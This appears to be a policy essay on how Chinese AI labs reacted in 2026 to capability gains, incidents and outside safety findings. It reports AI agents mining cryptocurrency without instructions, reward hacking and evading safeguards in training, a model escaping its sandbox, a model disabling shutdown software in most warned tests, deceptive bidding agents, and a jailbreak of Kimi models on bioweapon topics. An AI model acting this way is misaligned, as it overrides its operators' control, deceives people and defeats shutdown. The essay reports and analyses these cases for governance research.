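The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, lists staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax among its experts and contributors. Its advice goes well beyond the current rules. It recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A disclaimer states that the report doesn't represent the position of any institution, so it doesn't commit the four companies to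 running those tests.

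## How labs respond to stronger models, incidents and outside findings

A lab's behaviour after an event is often better evidence of its motives than what its staff tell visitors. If stronger models lead to more safety work, a lab should do more each time it releases a better one. If rules or embarrassment matter most, changes should follow a new rule or a public exposure, even when the model stays the same. In 2026 several Chinese labs released stronger models, faced new rules and received bad publicity within a few months, so separating these causes requires looking closely at the timing and type of each response.

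### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The press covered an early case in March. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 200 documents.

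If Eric Xu is right, a developer becomes more careful once it has experienced such a risk itself. Yet by 3 June the Future of Life Institute had found no dangerous-capability tests for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. This is only slight evidence against his argument, because three months is short and the ROME researchers may have had no influence over Qwen.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave Chinese labs a reason to worry about their agents, but one lab, Z.ai, also benefited from having few restrictions. American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 agreed. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that the publicity gave Chinese open models another boost. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said that all defenders needed "more powerful models without restrictions".

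Chinese state media celebrated Z.ai's model, which Xinhua wrote had "saved the day", according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that the model helped the company contain the attack quickly. But Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who read the two main investigations closely, saw no evidence that open models did much to stop the attack while it was under way.

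About a month after the break-in, Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks. A company that cared only about pleasing customers would have released the model as freely as the previous one. The staged release favours the capability explanation, because Z.ai thought the new model was much better at hacking. But the break-in may also have made the company more cautious, and one case can't separate the two causes.

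Other people in China called for larger changes. A co-founder of Qihoo 360, a big cybersecurity company, wanted stricter disclosure of incidents and hard limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access. A researcher at an institute under the industry ministry advised treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Chinese labs could easily learn what had gone wrong, because OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports in Chinese too. ChinaTalk's writers nevertheless thought the Chinese government did not yet feel much urgency.

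Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself. If none had, Chinese labs had less reason to react than OpenAI did. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese incidents might go unreported. MiniMax disclosed in December that M4 had escaped its sandbox, which makes his caution look sensible.

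### Moonshot's slow reply

On 23 July the British and American AI institutes published their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The weights were public by the end of the month, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026). Moonshot may already have promised customers a release date, but it released the weights, which it could not undo, days after two governments had told it about the problem.

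Another warning that same week came from Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems. It had found a jailbreak that got two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss subjects such as biological weapons. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage. On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, Mindgard published a blog post that left out the key details of its method. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

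Moonshot then told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. It also said it welcomed outside testing.

This sequence suggests embarrassment more than any other cause. The jailbroken models had not become more capable between the first email and the BBC's call, and neither report mentions a new rule that required an answer. A small company may have nobody assigned to read such emails, or may mistake a security firm's message for a sales pitch. But replying takes little effort, and Moonshot did reply once a journalist was involved.

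Moonshot's reply also partly supports the disclosure explanation. The company told Mindgard by email that its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations, so it apparently runs refusal tests that it doesn't publish. A high refusal rate is compatible with Mindgard's finding if Moonshot mostly tested plain requests, because a model can refuse nearly all of those and still comply after a long series of prompts.

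Mindgard's result shows that the safeguards failed, but Mindgard did not establish whether the models' answers would work in practice, so the result doesn't show that the models could have helped anyone build a weapon. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from the attention.

### What DeepSeek meant by "untrustworthy"

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek paper that Liang Wenfeng co-wrote, became known for the phrase "Agent execution is untrustworthy". The paper is mainly about computing infrastructure. It describes DSec, the system that creates sandboxes for DeepSeek's agents while they train or take tests, and lists seven features of this work that the system has to handle, such as sudden bursts of demand. Another is that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other work on the same machines.

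Huang and colleagues assume that an agent may do damage, as engineers routinely do with programs they didn't write. They separate the agents' sandboxes from the servers that train the models, allowing only one route between them. They run some sandboxes inside virtual machines as a second barrier. They can also set network rules for each sandbox, for instance to let an agent download packages from one software library but not another.

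According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek said that agents in its training system had looked for answers through unintended channels and had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. The company responded by tightening access controls. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) likewise described agents that had learned to exploit loopholes instead of solving problems as intended.

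DeepSeek's response fits the idea that labs act on risks they have experienced themselves. But a company would also respond this way for purely commercial reasons, because an agent that cheats in training learns to cheat instead of learning to program. The Hugging Face break-in probably prompted little of this work. Huang and colleagues published in September, but many of their measurements date from early 2026, so the system was already running months before the break-in.

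The paper also weakens the resource explanation. One unit of DSec creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, so a thousand runs of a hacking test would use about 0.03% of its daily supply. DeepSeek would also need chips to run the model during the tests, but it has already built much of the expensive equipment. DSec also handles security tasks, so DeepSeek may already have results that bear on its models' hacking ability, though Huang and colleagues don't say whether those tasks measure it.

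### Changes since October

The clearest change in practice came when Moonshot removed cyber data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 24 October. According to Maier (2026), a newsletter post written with AI help, Moonshot did this because the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the practice environments.

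Moonshot measured the effect of the removal using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and found a fall from 90.5% to 81%. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target.

Moonshot's change largely fits the capability explanation, since the lab saw a dangerous ability growing and acted before releasing the weights. But the institutes' July report may also have prompted the work. The change concerned hacking, which the institutes had tested, rather than biological weapons, which had drawn the attention in Mindgard's case. If Moonshot had acted mainly to answer the BBC, stronger protection against jailbreaks would have been the obvious first step.

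New rules are a less likely cause. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reported that China had proposed export controls a week earlier, including a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot could hardly have retrained and tested such a large model in a week. But it might have known about the proposal in advance, since Chinese AI companies often talk to their regulators.

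Moonshot also stated the follower argument itself, which Nathan Labenz had only been able to infer from private conversations. It said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But Moonshot also says the trimmed model is still better at hacking than K3, so the release let attackers download a stronger tool than the one the institutes had worried about.

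Outsiders can't yet measure how much safer Moonshot's method made the model. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. Moonshot used a different test for K3.1 Pro. An independent group could run both models on the same tasks.

Fangcun AI, the Beijing group, found that the October update of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's newest model, did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, The Straits Times reported. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Some of the improvement over earlier models may come from following instructions better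 in general, which paying customers want anyway. The model also often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight developers in November, and MiniMax described M4's escape when it launched the model in December. By late 2026, Chinese labs were disclosing more about safety than a year earlier, but mostly about hacking and agents, which they had direct experience of and which affect their business. They still disclosed less about biology, although their models were improving there too, or at least in general ability.

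### Why papers grew faster than tests

Chinese research on frontier safety grew much earlier and faster than the labs' own published testing. Concordia AI counted 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, roughly 25 times as many as in 2023. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz put the monthly total for the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. Concordia's count doesn't measure the quality of the papers and depends on which ones it includes, but the growth is too large to be explained by how the papers were classified.

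Universities do most of this work. Professors build their careers on papers, including papers about alarming behaviour, whereas a lab that finds the same behaviour may have to delay a launch or explain itself to customers. Researchers also don't need a lab's permission to study a model that anyone can download or rent.

In March 2026, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for contracts in a simulated business tender. According to The Straits Times, at least one false claim appeared in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, and in 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models gave similar results.

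Universities also reward novel research, whereas a lab has to repeat the same tests on every new model. In 2025 ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that two of the three Chinese safety benchmarks it checked had not been updated for well over a year. CAICT, the government-affiliated think tank, still published results every quarter, but on a narrower range of subjects. Its first round, in April 2024, covered power-seeking by models, while the early 2025 round covered only hallucinations.

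The growth in papers is evidence against blaming the lack of lab tests on weak models or a shortage of expertise. University researchers, who usually have far less computing power than Alibaba, started testing for deception and self-copying when Chinese models were much weaker. But universities can't test a model before its release or decide whether to release it.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

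Nobody appears to have run any of the four studies below, though parts of the data exist.

Researchers could study how the publication of dangerous-capability results relates to model capability and developer revenue. For every main model from the nine Chinese and six comparison developers, they would record whether these results were available on launch day, the model's ability at launch, its distance behind the best model, the developer's revenue over the previous year, and whether the weights were open. SemiAnalysis has already collected much of the data on the Chinese developers.

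If developers with equal revenue published no more safety work as their models improved, this would count against the capability explanation. If publication rose with capability but not with revenue, this would count against the resource explanation. The follower argument would be weaker if distance behind the leader made no difference. If Chinese labs still published less than American labs with similar models and revenue, neither weaker models nor lower revenue could explain the remaining gap. The main difficulty is that capability and revenue tend to rise together, so the researchers would need to look for companies where they didn't, such as Meta. Many start-ups also keep their revenue private.

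CNA reported that Z.ai raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July 2026, enough to pay for Scott Alexander's $25 million testing programme 160 times over. Researchers could compare Z.ai's tests, safety job advertisements and safety staff in the six months before and after the sale. As a comparison, they would need a similar lab that improved its models over the same period without raising money.

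Finding no difference between the two labs would count heavily against the resource explanation. If testing increased only at Z.ai, that would count against the claim that only stronger models prompt more testing. A private funding round would give cleaner evidence than a first stock-market listing, because a listing also brings lawyers, disclosure duties and public attention.

A testing group could offer free pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities to several labs that say they can't afford them. The group would provide the staff and computing power, commit to a firm deadline and promise confidentiality. It could choose at random which labs got the offer first and use the others as a comparison.

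If a lab were offered a fast, free and private test of an unreleased model and turned it down, it could no longer blame a lack of money or staff. Accepting would support the resource explanation, but accepting and keeping the results secret would favour the disclosure explanation. The offer should come from a Chinese group, because a lab might refuse to show an unreleased model to foreigners for reasons unrelated to safety. Fangcun AI already tests DeepSeek's public models, so the new step would be giving it early access to unreleased ones. Mindgard's emails to Moonshot were a crude version of this experiment. Moonshot received a free finding and didn't respond until the BBC called, but two unanswered emails from a foreign company are weak evidence.

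Mint reported that DeepSeek says it runs tests throughout development, and Moonshot mentioned refusal tests in its email to Mindgard, but outsiders can't check either lab's tests. An auditor could read the internal records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a summary showing how many tests each lab ran for each kind of risk, whether it ran them before or after release, and whether any result changed the model or delayed the launch.

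If an auditor found few tests for severe risks in the labs' records, the explanation that labs test but don't publish would fail. Finding many would rule out the claims that labs are too poor to test or see no need to, and would leave open why they don't publish the results. Tests clustered just before regulatory reviews would support the explanation that labs test because of the rules. Labs with good records would be more likely to let an auditor in, so the auditor should also report which labs refused. For comparison, the auditor should read the records of at least one American company.
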